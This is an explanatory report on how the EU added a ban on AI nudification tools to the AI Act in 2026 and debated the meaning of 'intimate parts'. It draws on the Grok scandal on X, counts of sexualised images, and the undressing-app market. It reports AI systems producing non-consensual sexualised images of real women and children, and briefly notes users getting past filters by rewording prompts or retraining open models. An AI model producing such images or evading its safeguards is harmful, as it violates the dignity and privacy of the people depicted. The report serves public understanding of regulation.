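# The EU's definition of "intimate parts" in its ban on AI nudification tools

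## What was the EU negotiating in April 2026, and why did it need to define "intimate parts"?

In April 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, were negotiating amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One amendment would ban AI tools that produce nude or sexual pictures of real people without their consent. To draft it, the negotiators had to decide which body parts count as "intimate". A European Commission draft that Politico reported on 23 April left open whether to include breasts. The negotiators eventually included exposed female breasts, and the EU adopted the amendments in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The list of body parts is in an explanatory paragraph of that law, not in a binding article. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

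### What a nudification tool does

A nudification tool is an AI system that turns a picture of a real person into a nude or sexual one. Using one takes no skill. According to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer for the German news site netzpolitik.org, the user signs up with an email address and uploads an ordinary portrait, and the first few images are free. The service does not require the consent of the person in the portrait.

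According to Euronews (2026), the software then analyses the outline of the clothed body and, within seconds, renders a photorealistic synthetic naked body in its place. It uses diffusion models, which are image generators trained on huge collections of pictures to build a new picture out of random noise.

The model keeps the person's real face but invents the body. A photograph of a woman in a winter coat holds no information about the skin under the coat, so the model fills the space with a plausible body based on patterns in its training pictures. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a survey of the technologies behind such images, reports that DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce nude men because its developers had trained it only on images of women.

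The body in a nudified image is a guess, but this gives the person little protection because anyone who knows their face will recognise them. It also gives the tool's maker no defence. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a depiction can be realistic even if it doesn't match the person's actual appearance, as long as it looks credible. The law's term for the output is non-consensual intimate material, which means images, video, audio or similar material that shows a person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their consent.

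Some of these tools are made only to undress people in photos. Others are general image generators or chatbots that people use the same way, and Köver notes that the ban covers both. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's reporting that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis, and a general chatbot, Grok, was at the centre of the scandal that preceded the ban. This variety makes the definition harder to write, because dedicated undressing apps are made to produce full nudity, while a chatbot's image may stop at underwear, at bare breasts or somewhere in between. Lawmakers have to decide at what point the image becomes unlawful.

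*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the web forum 4chan, defines the practice as the use of generative AI to make non-consensual "sexually explicit imagery of real individuals". That is clear enough for research, but a company that could be fined under the same wording would want to know whether a topless picture counts as sexually explicit.

### Why the AI Act regulates systems and not single pictures

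Criminal law deals with the people who commit the abuse, though national rules on digital sexual violence still vary widely across the EU. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms, deals mainly with how these pictures spread. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief that the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch published during the negotiations, saw a gap in these laws. They wanted the EU to amend the AI Act to hold those who supply and operate the tools to account.

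The AI Act suits that purpose because it treats AI systems much as other EU laws treat products. The greater the risk a system poses, the more its maker has to do before selling it. Software that sorts job applications, for example, is "high-risk", and a company may sell it after meeting requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Article 5 bans the practices that pose the greatest risk, including certain kinds of social scoring, however well a company documents them.

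The ban on nudification tools is a new entry in that list. It covers placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it. The first two apply to providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed, and then offer it or put it into service under their own name. The third applies to deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority. The AI Act's general definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. An advertising agency that ran a celebrity's photo through an undressing app would therefore be a deployer, while a teenager who did the same to a classmate's photo at home ordinarily would not, though criminal law may still apply to the teenager.

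The AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the Union, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act. Violating the ban carries the highest penalties in the Act. The fine can be up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

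A provider breaches the ban only if it intended its system to produce the forbidden material, or if it released a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces it, without reasonable and adequate safeguards. A single forbidden picture does not by itself put the provider in breach. A regulator needs a description of the forbidden material to apply either test, and an engineer needs one to decide what a filter should block. So although the ban is about systems, it depends on a definition of pictures, and "intimate parts" is half of that definition.

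### How the negotiators came to be writing it

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council each work out a position on the proposal. It becomes law only if both approve the same text.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others, and this one was meant to make the AI Act easier for companies to follow, largely by postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The proposal contained no ban on nudification tools. Parliament and the Council each added one to their own positions in March 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

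When Parliament and the Council disagree, they usually settle their differences in trilogues, which are closed negotiations over a common text, with the Commission taking part. Parliament sends its rapporteurs, the members in charge of the file, who in this case were Arba Kokalari of Sweden and Michael McNamara of Ireland. Drafts are not normally public, so most people had to rely on a press report to learn that the negotiators had not yet settled whether breasts would count as "intimate parts".

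Without an agreement, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would have taken effect on 2 August 2026, before the technical standards companies needed were ready. Talks on simplifying the Act stalled on 29 April, Eunews (2026) reported. The third trilogue ended in a provisional agreement on 7 May after nine hours, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

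A provisional agreement still needs a legal and linguistic check and formal votes by Parliament and the Council. Parliament approved the agreement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. A footnote in the signed text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dates that vote to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The law is dated 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July.

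The printed law has two parts, and the difference between them matters for the list of body parts. The recitals, which are the numbered paragraphs after the word "Whereas", explain why the lawmakers acted and how they understood their own terms. The articles come next and contain the rules. Articles use "shall" to set out what someone must do, while recitals use "should". A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear word in an article, but a recital does not bind anyone on its own and cannot override the article it explains.

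The words "intimate parts" are in Article 5, but the list of what they mean is in recital 12. After the May agreement, McNamara acknowledged to reporters that the negotiators had drawn up a list "but it is in the preamble", according to Eunews.

### Two triggers

The ban applies to realistic material about an identifiable person who has not given explicit consent, if it shows either the person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Parliament's draft of March 2026 already had both criteria, as Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update* (2026) shows. Sexual depictions of children come under a separate prohibition, with a definition that the EU took from an older directive.

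Suppose someone uploads a holiday photo of a woman standing on a beach promenade, and the tool returns a picture of her having sex. The sexual-activity trigger covers that picture, and nobody has to consult a list of body parts. If the tool instead returns the same photo with her clothes removed, the trigger does not apply, because she is not doing anything sexual.

Undressing apps typically produce a picture of a woman merely standing naked, which is also what the word "nudification" brings to mind. The article has no general category of nudity, so the ban covers such a picture only if it shows a part of the body that counts as intimate. Whether it does depends on what the phrase "intimate parts" includes.

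Any sensible definition of "intimate parts" includes the genitals, so it would cover a full-length, frontal nude picture. But many of the photos that people post of themselves end at the waist or the chest. If a tool undresses a woman in one of these, her breasts may be the only visible body part that could count as intimate. Unless the definition included breasts, the picture would fall outside both triggers, however real it looked and however much it harmed her, and a provider could argue that a tool limited to topless pictures was lawful under Article 5.

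The April draft left open whether "intimate parts" included breasts. That choice alone would decide whether the ban covered a very common kind of picture of women and girls, whom the abuse disproportionately affects, according to Ding and colleagues.

If the negotiators had left "intimate parts" for the courts to define, the national authorities that share enforcement of the ban with the Commission's AI Office could have interpreted the term in 27 different ways. Providers would also have had to guess what it covered. A cautious company might have blocked every picture with bare skin in it, while a less cautious one might have allowed toplessness until a court ruled against it.

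The more body parts the list includes, the more often an Article 5 prohibition could cover legitimate uses, which would then need consent to be lawful. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann warned that the ban should not affect legitimate ways of creating or editing nude images, such as those that involve no real person or that have the consent of the people shown. Doctors work with images of breasts every day, and clothing retailers offer try-on tools that put garments, including underwear, on a customer's own photo. With exposed breasts on the list, a lingerie shop's try-on tool stays outside the ban as long as its pictures keep breasts and the other listed parts covered. If the pictures expose them, the shop needs the customer's explicit consent.

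## What did Grok and the nudification apps produce?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns both the chatbot Grok and the social network X. Grok has its own account on X and replies publicly when a user mentions it in a post. People were using it to undress women months before the scandal, according to a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media, cited by Ding and colleagues, about Grok removing women's clothes in public on X. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European NGO AI Forensics, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's own website in August 2025, which let users generate adult content, including full nudity. Requests to the X account to "put her in a bikini" multiplied through December.

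By then, according to an AFP report on LexisNexis, Grok had an editing feature on X that let users alter photos of real people with a short typed request. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January.

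### What users asked for

For the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image, and the words that stood out in those requests included "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing". About 95% of the mentions were replies to another post, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the original post's author.

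In a typical case, a woman posted a photo of herself on X, a stranger replied with a one-line request, and Grok published the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it immediately. A dedicated undressing app gives its result to the user, who has to share it before others can see it.

Most of the targets were not famous. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to label 20,000 images that Grok had produced, and it recognised a public figure in only 6% of them. Some targets were children. Teenage girls had posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as making them a ballerina. Men then replied asking Grok to show the girls in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok produced the image in every case that Bouchaud documented.

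The people making the requests seem to have been mostly men, though the evidence is weaker. Only 30% of their profile pictures showed a face, and software classified 83% of those faces as male.

### How X restricted the feature

Grok's account posted an apology on 28 December for sexualised images of two young girls. A few days later it posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The chatbot generates its posts, so they are weak evidence of what the company's engineers were doing. Sexualised images kept appearing in large numbers for most of another week. By 6 January governments around the world were protesting (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*).

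X first limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and on 9 January according to AI Forensics. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still undress people. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, so AI Forensics complained that X had monetised the restriction. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-subscribers could also still edit images and digitally undress people.

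Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. In mid-January, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account any longer to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, X's final rules blocked edited photos of real people in revealing clothing worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of the same kind only where they are illegal.

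AI Forensics found that about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire at the turn of the year, but fewer than 10% did by 13 and 14 January. A paywall would reduce the number of images but not necessarily change what they showed, so X had probably begun to filter requests by then. After the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new rules did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

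### The counts

Several groups tried to measure the flood while it was happening or shortly afterwards. They covered different days and counted different things.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, out of 4.4 million | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
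| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, out of 4.6 million | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | 24 hours around the turn of the year | Not reported | Sexualised images | Up to 6,700 an hour |

The best-known figure, 3 million, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them as sexualised. It then applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in the period, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error could change the total by only about 1%. The estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is scaled up from only 101 in the sample. Sampling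 error alone could change it by about a fifth in either direction.

CCDH's estimate of 3 million depends much more on what it meant by "sexualised". According to Conger and colleagues, an image counted if the person in it was posed sexually, wore revealing clothes such as underwear or a swimsuit, or was covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's own bikini picture fits that definition. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH also did not examine the prompts behind the images, so its total does not show how many of the people were real or had refused consent. The number of victims could be far lower than 3 million.

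Conger and colleagues reached a smaller number partly because they counted only images of women. They used one AI model to find the women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all images in the sample, close to the 41% Conger and colleagues reported in The New York Times. The two analyses used different models and covered almost entirely different days, so their agreement is good evidence that roughly two in five images were of this kind.

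Bloomberg published Oh's hourly count, which is lower than the rates that the other totals imply. CCDH's 3 million images over 11 days works out at about 11,400 an hour, and the 1.8 million in The New York Times at about 8,300. Oh also judged 85% of Grok's images to be sexualised, according to TechSpot. That is a much higher share than anyone else found, which suggests a broader definition or an unusual day.

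Copyleaks, a company that sells deepfake detection, gave a far lower estimate than the others. It put the rate at about one non-consensual sexual image a minute at one point around the turn of the year, according to a Washington Post report cited in NCOSE's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*. That is 60 an hour, less than a hundredth of Oh's figure. Copyleaks was trying to count only images made without consent, which may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it, since so many of the requests came from strangers.

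### How much of it was nudity

None of these counts gives a separate figure for nudity. Bouchaud's "minimal attire" category gave underwear and bikinis as examples, and a model applying it would probably have included naked people too. CCDH's category runs from swimwear to sexual positions. No one published a separate share for transparent clothing either. However, Bouchaud examined by hand the 2% of images in which people appeared to be 18 or younger, and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes.

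Grok's behaviour is the best indication of the missing number. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, it typically refused to generate nude images but would put the people in photos into revealing clothes. NCOSE, an American campaign group against sexual exploitation, notes that many of the requests were to strip people completely. On X, users generally got images of people in a bikini or underwear instead. Some later descriptions of the scandal miss this. For example, Bellissens (2026) writes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that people used Grok extensively to produce "nude images of women and children".

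AI Forensics, citing WIRED, reports that Grok Imagine, the image generator on Grok's own app and website, produced pictures and videos vastly more explicit than those on X, with full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics also analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It does not explain how it chose those conversations, so the finding cannot be generalised to all use of the app, but it does show that people were using Grok to produce such images.

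This split is awkward for a law built around a list of body parts. The images that caused the outcry were public, so researchers could count them, and they mostly showed people whose genitals and breasts were covered. The images that a list would most clearly apply to came from a private service, and nobody has a total for them. The evidence suggests to me that the list applies to a small part of the 3 million, though whether a bikini picture can ever fall under the ban also depends on the final wording.

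AI Forensics had identified the problem in January, before either Parliament or the Council had adopted a text. Its brief objected to legal definitions limited to "sexually explicit" content, because fake bikini pictures also harm women, as does an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A list of intimate parts would not cover the hijab example, since none of the lists include hair. This example supports making consent the test whatever the picture shows, but such a rule would also cover many ordinary edits.

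### The dedicated apps

Grok was not the only source of these pictures, even on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes for AlgorithmWatch that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it. A market of dedicated undressing services is behind much of the wider problem, and a list of intimate parts covers their output far better than it covers Grok's bikini pictures.

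*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a study of the technology behind such images, reported more than 200 dedicated nudifier services in April 2025. It also reported more than 1,700 paid "deep fake creation services". The study found that Google listed deepfake tools at the top of its search results and that Mastercard and Visa let the services take payment.

The most recent traffic figures come from *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation with Benjamin Shultz for the publication Indicator. The ten most-visited nudifier websites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. On the morning of 2 December, when the ban began to apply, nine of the ten were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The figures show that demand persisted for most of a year after the scandal, but they cannot be compared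 with the millions of images that Grok posted, because one visitor may leave at once and another may make dozens of pictures.

Price is little barrier to using nudification sites. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent person, to avoid using anyone's photo without consent. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Many of the sites can also turn a photo into an explicit video.

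The sites' main safeguard appears to be a checkbox or pop-up asking the user to confirm that the person in the photo has agreed. The test picture did not show a real person, so the test cannot prove that a site would have accepted a photo of an actual woman who had not agreed. But a checkbox does not help a site distinguish between the two kinds of picture. Mantzarlis argues that regulators will need either full visibility into how the sites process uploads or a legally protected way to test them with photos donated by real people.

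The apps spread partly through their own users. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six Reddit communities devoted to adult AI images and found 3,683 submissions that mentioned a commercial nudification app. In one of the smaller communities, these made up 41.5% of all submissions. About 9% of the 17,386 users had mentioned such an app at least once, and those users were also likely to share referral codes, which typically reward a customer for recruiting another. Most of the top ten promoters shared referral links for more than one app, so if one app closed, they would still have another to promote.

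There is less evidence about the victims because the apps do not publish what they make. The 4chan study, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, gives an idea of how routine the practice has become on that forum. It used a language model to spot requests, with instructions that a photo of a clothed person with little or no text was usually a request for nudification.

Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission was asking Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading. Mantzarlis and Shultz had found that the websites still relied on mainstream companies, including Google and the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, and that the platform behind one of the websites was advertising on Meta.

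### The investigations of X

French authorities opened an investigation into the Grok deepfakes on 2 January, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, followed on 12 January. Data protection authorities acted next, on the ground that a photo of an identifiable person and a fake made from it are both personal data. The British authority, the ICO (2026), announced formal investigations of X's Irish company and of xAI on 3 February. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry on 17 February into the apparent creation and publication of intimate or sexualised images of people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, including children. Neither authority appears to have published a decision by early December 2026. In November the Irish regulator got X to suspend a different practice, training AI models on information about other people that an AI agent called Grok Bot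 had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

The largest EU case is under the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had done so before it deployed Grok's functions in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risks include gender-based violence, harm to physical and mental well-being, and the spread of illegal content such as manipulated sexually explicit images. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report on Grok before launching the functions.

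*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics agrees that X did not mention Grok, but notes that the company had named generative AI in general as a significant source of risk.

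The investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The Commission has ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. According to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), the €120 million fine X received in late 2025 belongs to a separate case, in which the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026.

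Commentators disagree about how much of Grok the DSA covers. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X had to include it in its risk assessments. Vergnolle also asks whether the scandal shows that Europe needs new rules on AI or should enforce the ones it has. AI Forensics took a narrower view of the DSA in January, writing that it did not cover Grok's own website and mobile app. If AI Forensics is right, the DSA applied to the bikini pictures on X but not to the service that was producing full nudity.

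## How did a ban on these tools enter the AI Act amendments?

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to save companies work rather than to ban any AI tools. Niestadt's (2026) briefing for Parliament's research service, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists the main changes in the November 2025 proposal, including the delay to the high-risk rules, simpler paperwork for mid-sized companies and fewer systems to register. The Commission expected companies to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as technical.

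The proposal opened the AI Act for amendment just before the Grok scandal. Parliament and the Council can add to a proposal as well as cut it, so they could include a new prohibition even though that is hardly a technical change.

### The calls for a ban

By 8 January 2026, MEPs from the liberal group Renew Europe had written to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking for immediate action on Grok. One of them, Veronika Cifrová, wanted Europe to ban nudifiers "full stop", according to *Grok’s AI porn must stop* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026).

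A week later, 57 MEPs from the centre-right to the far left urged the Commission to ban nudification apps under the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year, and the Commission had missed its first deadline in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

The original AI Act had no such ban partly because governments disliked bans in general. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, said that "bans were considered almost toxic, especially by the Member States". She thought only a massive scandal across several countries could have made them consider one (IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*), and such a scandal occurred in January 2026.

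### Was existing law enough?

Some supporters of a ban also thought the EU could already act. Cifrová argued that the Commission could open formal proceedings at once, and the Commission did so under the DSA later that month. It called what Grok had done illegal under existing European rules. If the investigation finds a breach, X could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The DSA also offers a faster remedy for individual pictures. Commission official Agarwal told MEPs that national authorities can order a platform to remove specific illegal images and that platforms can comply within hours, IAPP reported. The Commission had also asked Google and Apple about their app stores' policies on nudifying apps, which it treats as a systemic risk. But Agarwal pointed to the AI Act when addressing whether the EU could ban the apps outright.

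The existing AI Act did not ban nudification tools. The Commission confirmed this in reply to a question from Barry Andrews and other MEPs, and said that even apps that generate child sexual abuse material were not banned (The Irish Times, *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law*, 2026). The Act did require providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial, but that duty would not start until August 2026 at the earliest. It would also have done little for victims, because people could still make and share fake nudes of them.

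If a stranger posts a nudified picture of a woman on X, an authority can order X to take it down, and the Commission can ask whether X did enough to prevent it. If a classmate makes the same picture on an undressing website and sends it to a few friends in private messages, the DSA's platform duties don't apply to the website, because it made the picture for a customer but didn't spread it as a platform would. Criminal law may apply to the classmate, depending on the country, but before the AI Act amendments no EU law prohibited the website's owner from offering the tool.

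The people who thought existing law sufficed had a good case about the Grok scandal, because that law left only a small gap for Grok's replies on X. Their case was weak for the wider market of stand-alone undressing apps, where the gap was much larger.

### How Parliament and the Council took up the ban

Parliament's two lead negotiators did not include a ban in their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Other groups then considered adding one by amendment. MEPs disagreed about whether the Act should name these apps or rely on broader provisions, and were looking for wording consistent with the rest of the AI rules. The Commission seemed open to using the omnibus for this purpose.

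The Greens say the ban was their initiative. Kim van Sparrentak, one of their negotiators, said they "had to push hard against Conservatives" to get it (Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*). But she said this in a press release claiming credit for the ban, and the 57 MEPs who asked for one in January included some from the centre-right. The resistance had faded or been defeated by 18 March, when the two lead committees adopted their joint position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). That vote was on the whole package, so it doesn't show how many of them cared about the ban.

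The member states' ambassadors had already adopted the Council's negotiating mandate, which also contained a ban, on 13 March, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*. The full Parliament adopted its own position on 26 March.

The Council's mandate contains an answer to the complaint that a prohibition has no place in a simplification bill. The Commission had justified the omnibus as a way to address "implementation challenges" in the AI Act. In a new recital, the Council wrote that the ban would also address such challenges by making the obligations of providers and deployers clearer. This tied the ban to the bill's stated purpose, but the argument is a bit of a stretch, since those companies had no such obligation before the ban.

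### From "sexualised" to "intimate parts"

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green and shadow rapporteur on the omnibus, proposed an early amendment aimed at "sexualised" material. Neither the Council's mandate of 13 March nor the committee report published by the European Parliament (2026) on 19 March uses that word. Both refer to a person's "intimate parts" and to "sexually explicit activities". The committee report does so in its recital on nudification, which the full chamber kept unchanged. Both institutions were using the newer wording by mid-March, more than a month before the dispute over breasts became public.

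The change narrowed the ban. "Sexualised" describes how a whole picture presents someone, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate had applied the word to swimwear and sexual poses. With that word in the law, a company whose chatbot generated pictures of strangers in bikinis would have had to argue that the pictures weren't sexual. Under the "intimate parts" wording, it only has to show that the bikinis cover those parts.

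There were still good reasons to drop the word. Two regulators could easily disagree about whether a given beach photo is sexualised, so the word was a poor basis for a fine of up to 7% of a company's turnover. The replacement also matched the language of Directive (EU) 2024/1385, the EU's law on violence against women, which member states had already accepted. The Council's recitals mention that directive as one of the laws the ban is aligned with, so consistency probably played a part.

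But "intimate parts" is no more precise than "sexualised". Someone still has to decide which body parts count as intimate, rather than whether the picture as a whole is sexualised.

Some people in Parliament's administration seem to have missed how narrow the new wording was. The official summary of Parliament's position, in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, describes a ban on systems that depict sexually explicit activities or intimate parts, "or that undresses that person". The adopted article omits this third category, which might have covered a tool that stripped a woman to her underwear.

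### The Council's and Parliament's drafts

The negotiators worked from a table that set the texts side by side, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Council's column comes from document ST 7322/26 and Parliament's from TA-10-2026-0098. The main differences on nudification were these:

| | Council, 13 March | Parliament, 26 March |
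|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Is "capable of" generating, manipulating or reproducing the material | Alters, manipulates or artificially generates the material |
| Type of material | Realistic images, videos, audio or similar | Realistic images or videos |
| What it depicts | An identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities | The same |
| Consent | Must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit | No conditions stated |
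| Safeguards | Their absence is part of the test for general tools | Effective ones exempt the provider or deployer |
| Lawful nude content | The article gives examples | No examples |
| Child sexual abuse material | Separate ban | No separate ban |
| Meaning of "intimate parts" | No definition in the article or recitals | No definition in the article or recitals |

Neither the Council nor Parliament named any body parts, but the Council explained its terms at much greater length. Like the final law, its recitals treated a depiction as realistic if it looked credible, and they applied this even where the setting was absurd. They excluded cartoons and physically impossible bodies. Parliament's single recital explained why such tools are harmful, citing dignity and privacy, and added that the ban respects freedom of expression and the arts.

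This omission mattered more in the Council's text because its article used the undefined term twice. The ban covered systems for depicting intimate parts but did not affect "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". A bikini picture clearly fits this exception, but a topless picture, which is also partially nude, fits it only if breasts are not intimate parts.

The separate ban on child sexual abuse material closed a gap in Parliament's version, which protected only identifiable people. A tool that produced such material showing invented children could have escaped Parliament's ban. Slaughter and May noted at the time that only the Council's proposal dealt with this material specifically.

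### How each draft treated tools with safeguards

Neither institution wanted to ban every image generator that someone might misuse. Parliament first prohibited any system that produced the material, then exempted providers and deployers who had taken effective measures to prevent its production and to continuously stop misuse after release. It added that the ban would not prevent companies from developing the underlying capabilities.

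The Council's definition of "capable" contained an early form of the final law's two tests for providers. A system counted as capable if its purpose was to produce the material, or if it foreseeably and reproducibly did so without "effective" safeguards. The final law requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards instead.

The two approaches would have led to much the same result for most general chatbots. They could differ in a close case, because Parliament's exemption reads like a defence that the company has to prove, while the Council's text would arguably require a regulator to show that the safeguards were missing.

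The Council also addressed the likely excuse that a system produces nudes only when users find the right trick. According to the recitals, a result is still reproducible if it takes special prompts or repeated attempts, as long as users can get it without significant technical modification. So a provider would still risk violating the ban if users could get past its filter by rewording a request five times. Someone who downloaded an open model and retrained it on pornography would have made a significant modification, and the original developer would have a much stronger defense.

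Under the Council's recitals, tools that allow intimate pictures also needed a reliable way to show that the person depicted had agreed, and the checkbox on a typical undressing site would fall far short of that. The Council suggested combining the user's consent with account authentication and controlled uploads.

The Council's wording was also flawed, because it banned the use of a "capable" system without requiring that the user be making forbidden material. Read literally, it would have prohibited a design studio from using a poorly protected image generator to draw a mountain. No government is likely to have intended this.

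In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Lagodinsky said that platforms would need robust safeguards, including filters on users' requests. Markéta Gregorová, another Green negotiator, expected the cost to be minimal for most providers because they already had such measures. That is plausible for the large chatbots, but having a filter does not show that it works reliably.

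### What industry and civil society asked for

Industry groups focused on other parts of the omnibus. Niestadt surveyed their positions in March and recorded none on the ban. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, wanted fixed dates for the high-risk rules and another six months to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content. Telecoms companies wanted the high-risk rules postponed further. Opposing the ban would have looked terrible, and if Gregorová was right about the cost, the large providers had little reason to do so. The undressing services had the most to lose, but they have no established trade association in Brussels.

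Shortly before the Commission published the omnibus bill, a coalition of campaign groups and trade unions called for a halt to any attempt to reopen the AI Act, because they feared a loss of digital rights. If the Commission had agreed, there would have been no omnibus in which to include the ban.

Once the Act was open to amendment, some organisations saw an opportunity to influence it. Child Helpline International says in *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that it lobbied decision-makers between February and May, passing on the concerns of children and survivors.

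AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but worried about it going too far. In their April policy brief, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that nobody can guarantee that users will never get around a safeguard, so the law should hold providers and deployers liable only if they failed to put adequate safeguards in place, not for every conceivable misuse. If a third party removed the safeguards from an open-source model and built an undressing app on it, they thought the third party should be liable, not the model's developer. This position was in one respect more lenient than the Council's text, which required safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material.

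They went further than either institution on consent. They wanted apps and general-purpose AI to obtain the consent of any real person shown in the content they create, with exceptions for art and satire. Applied strictly, that would cover someone who used an app to brighten a group photo. They also asked the lawmakers to define consent precisely, as the Council's draft already largely did. Their demands did not include a definition of intimate parts.

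## What was the dispute over breasts in April 2026?

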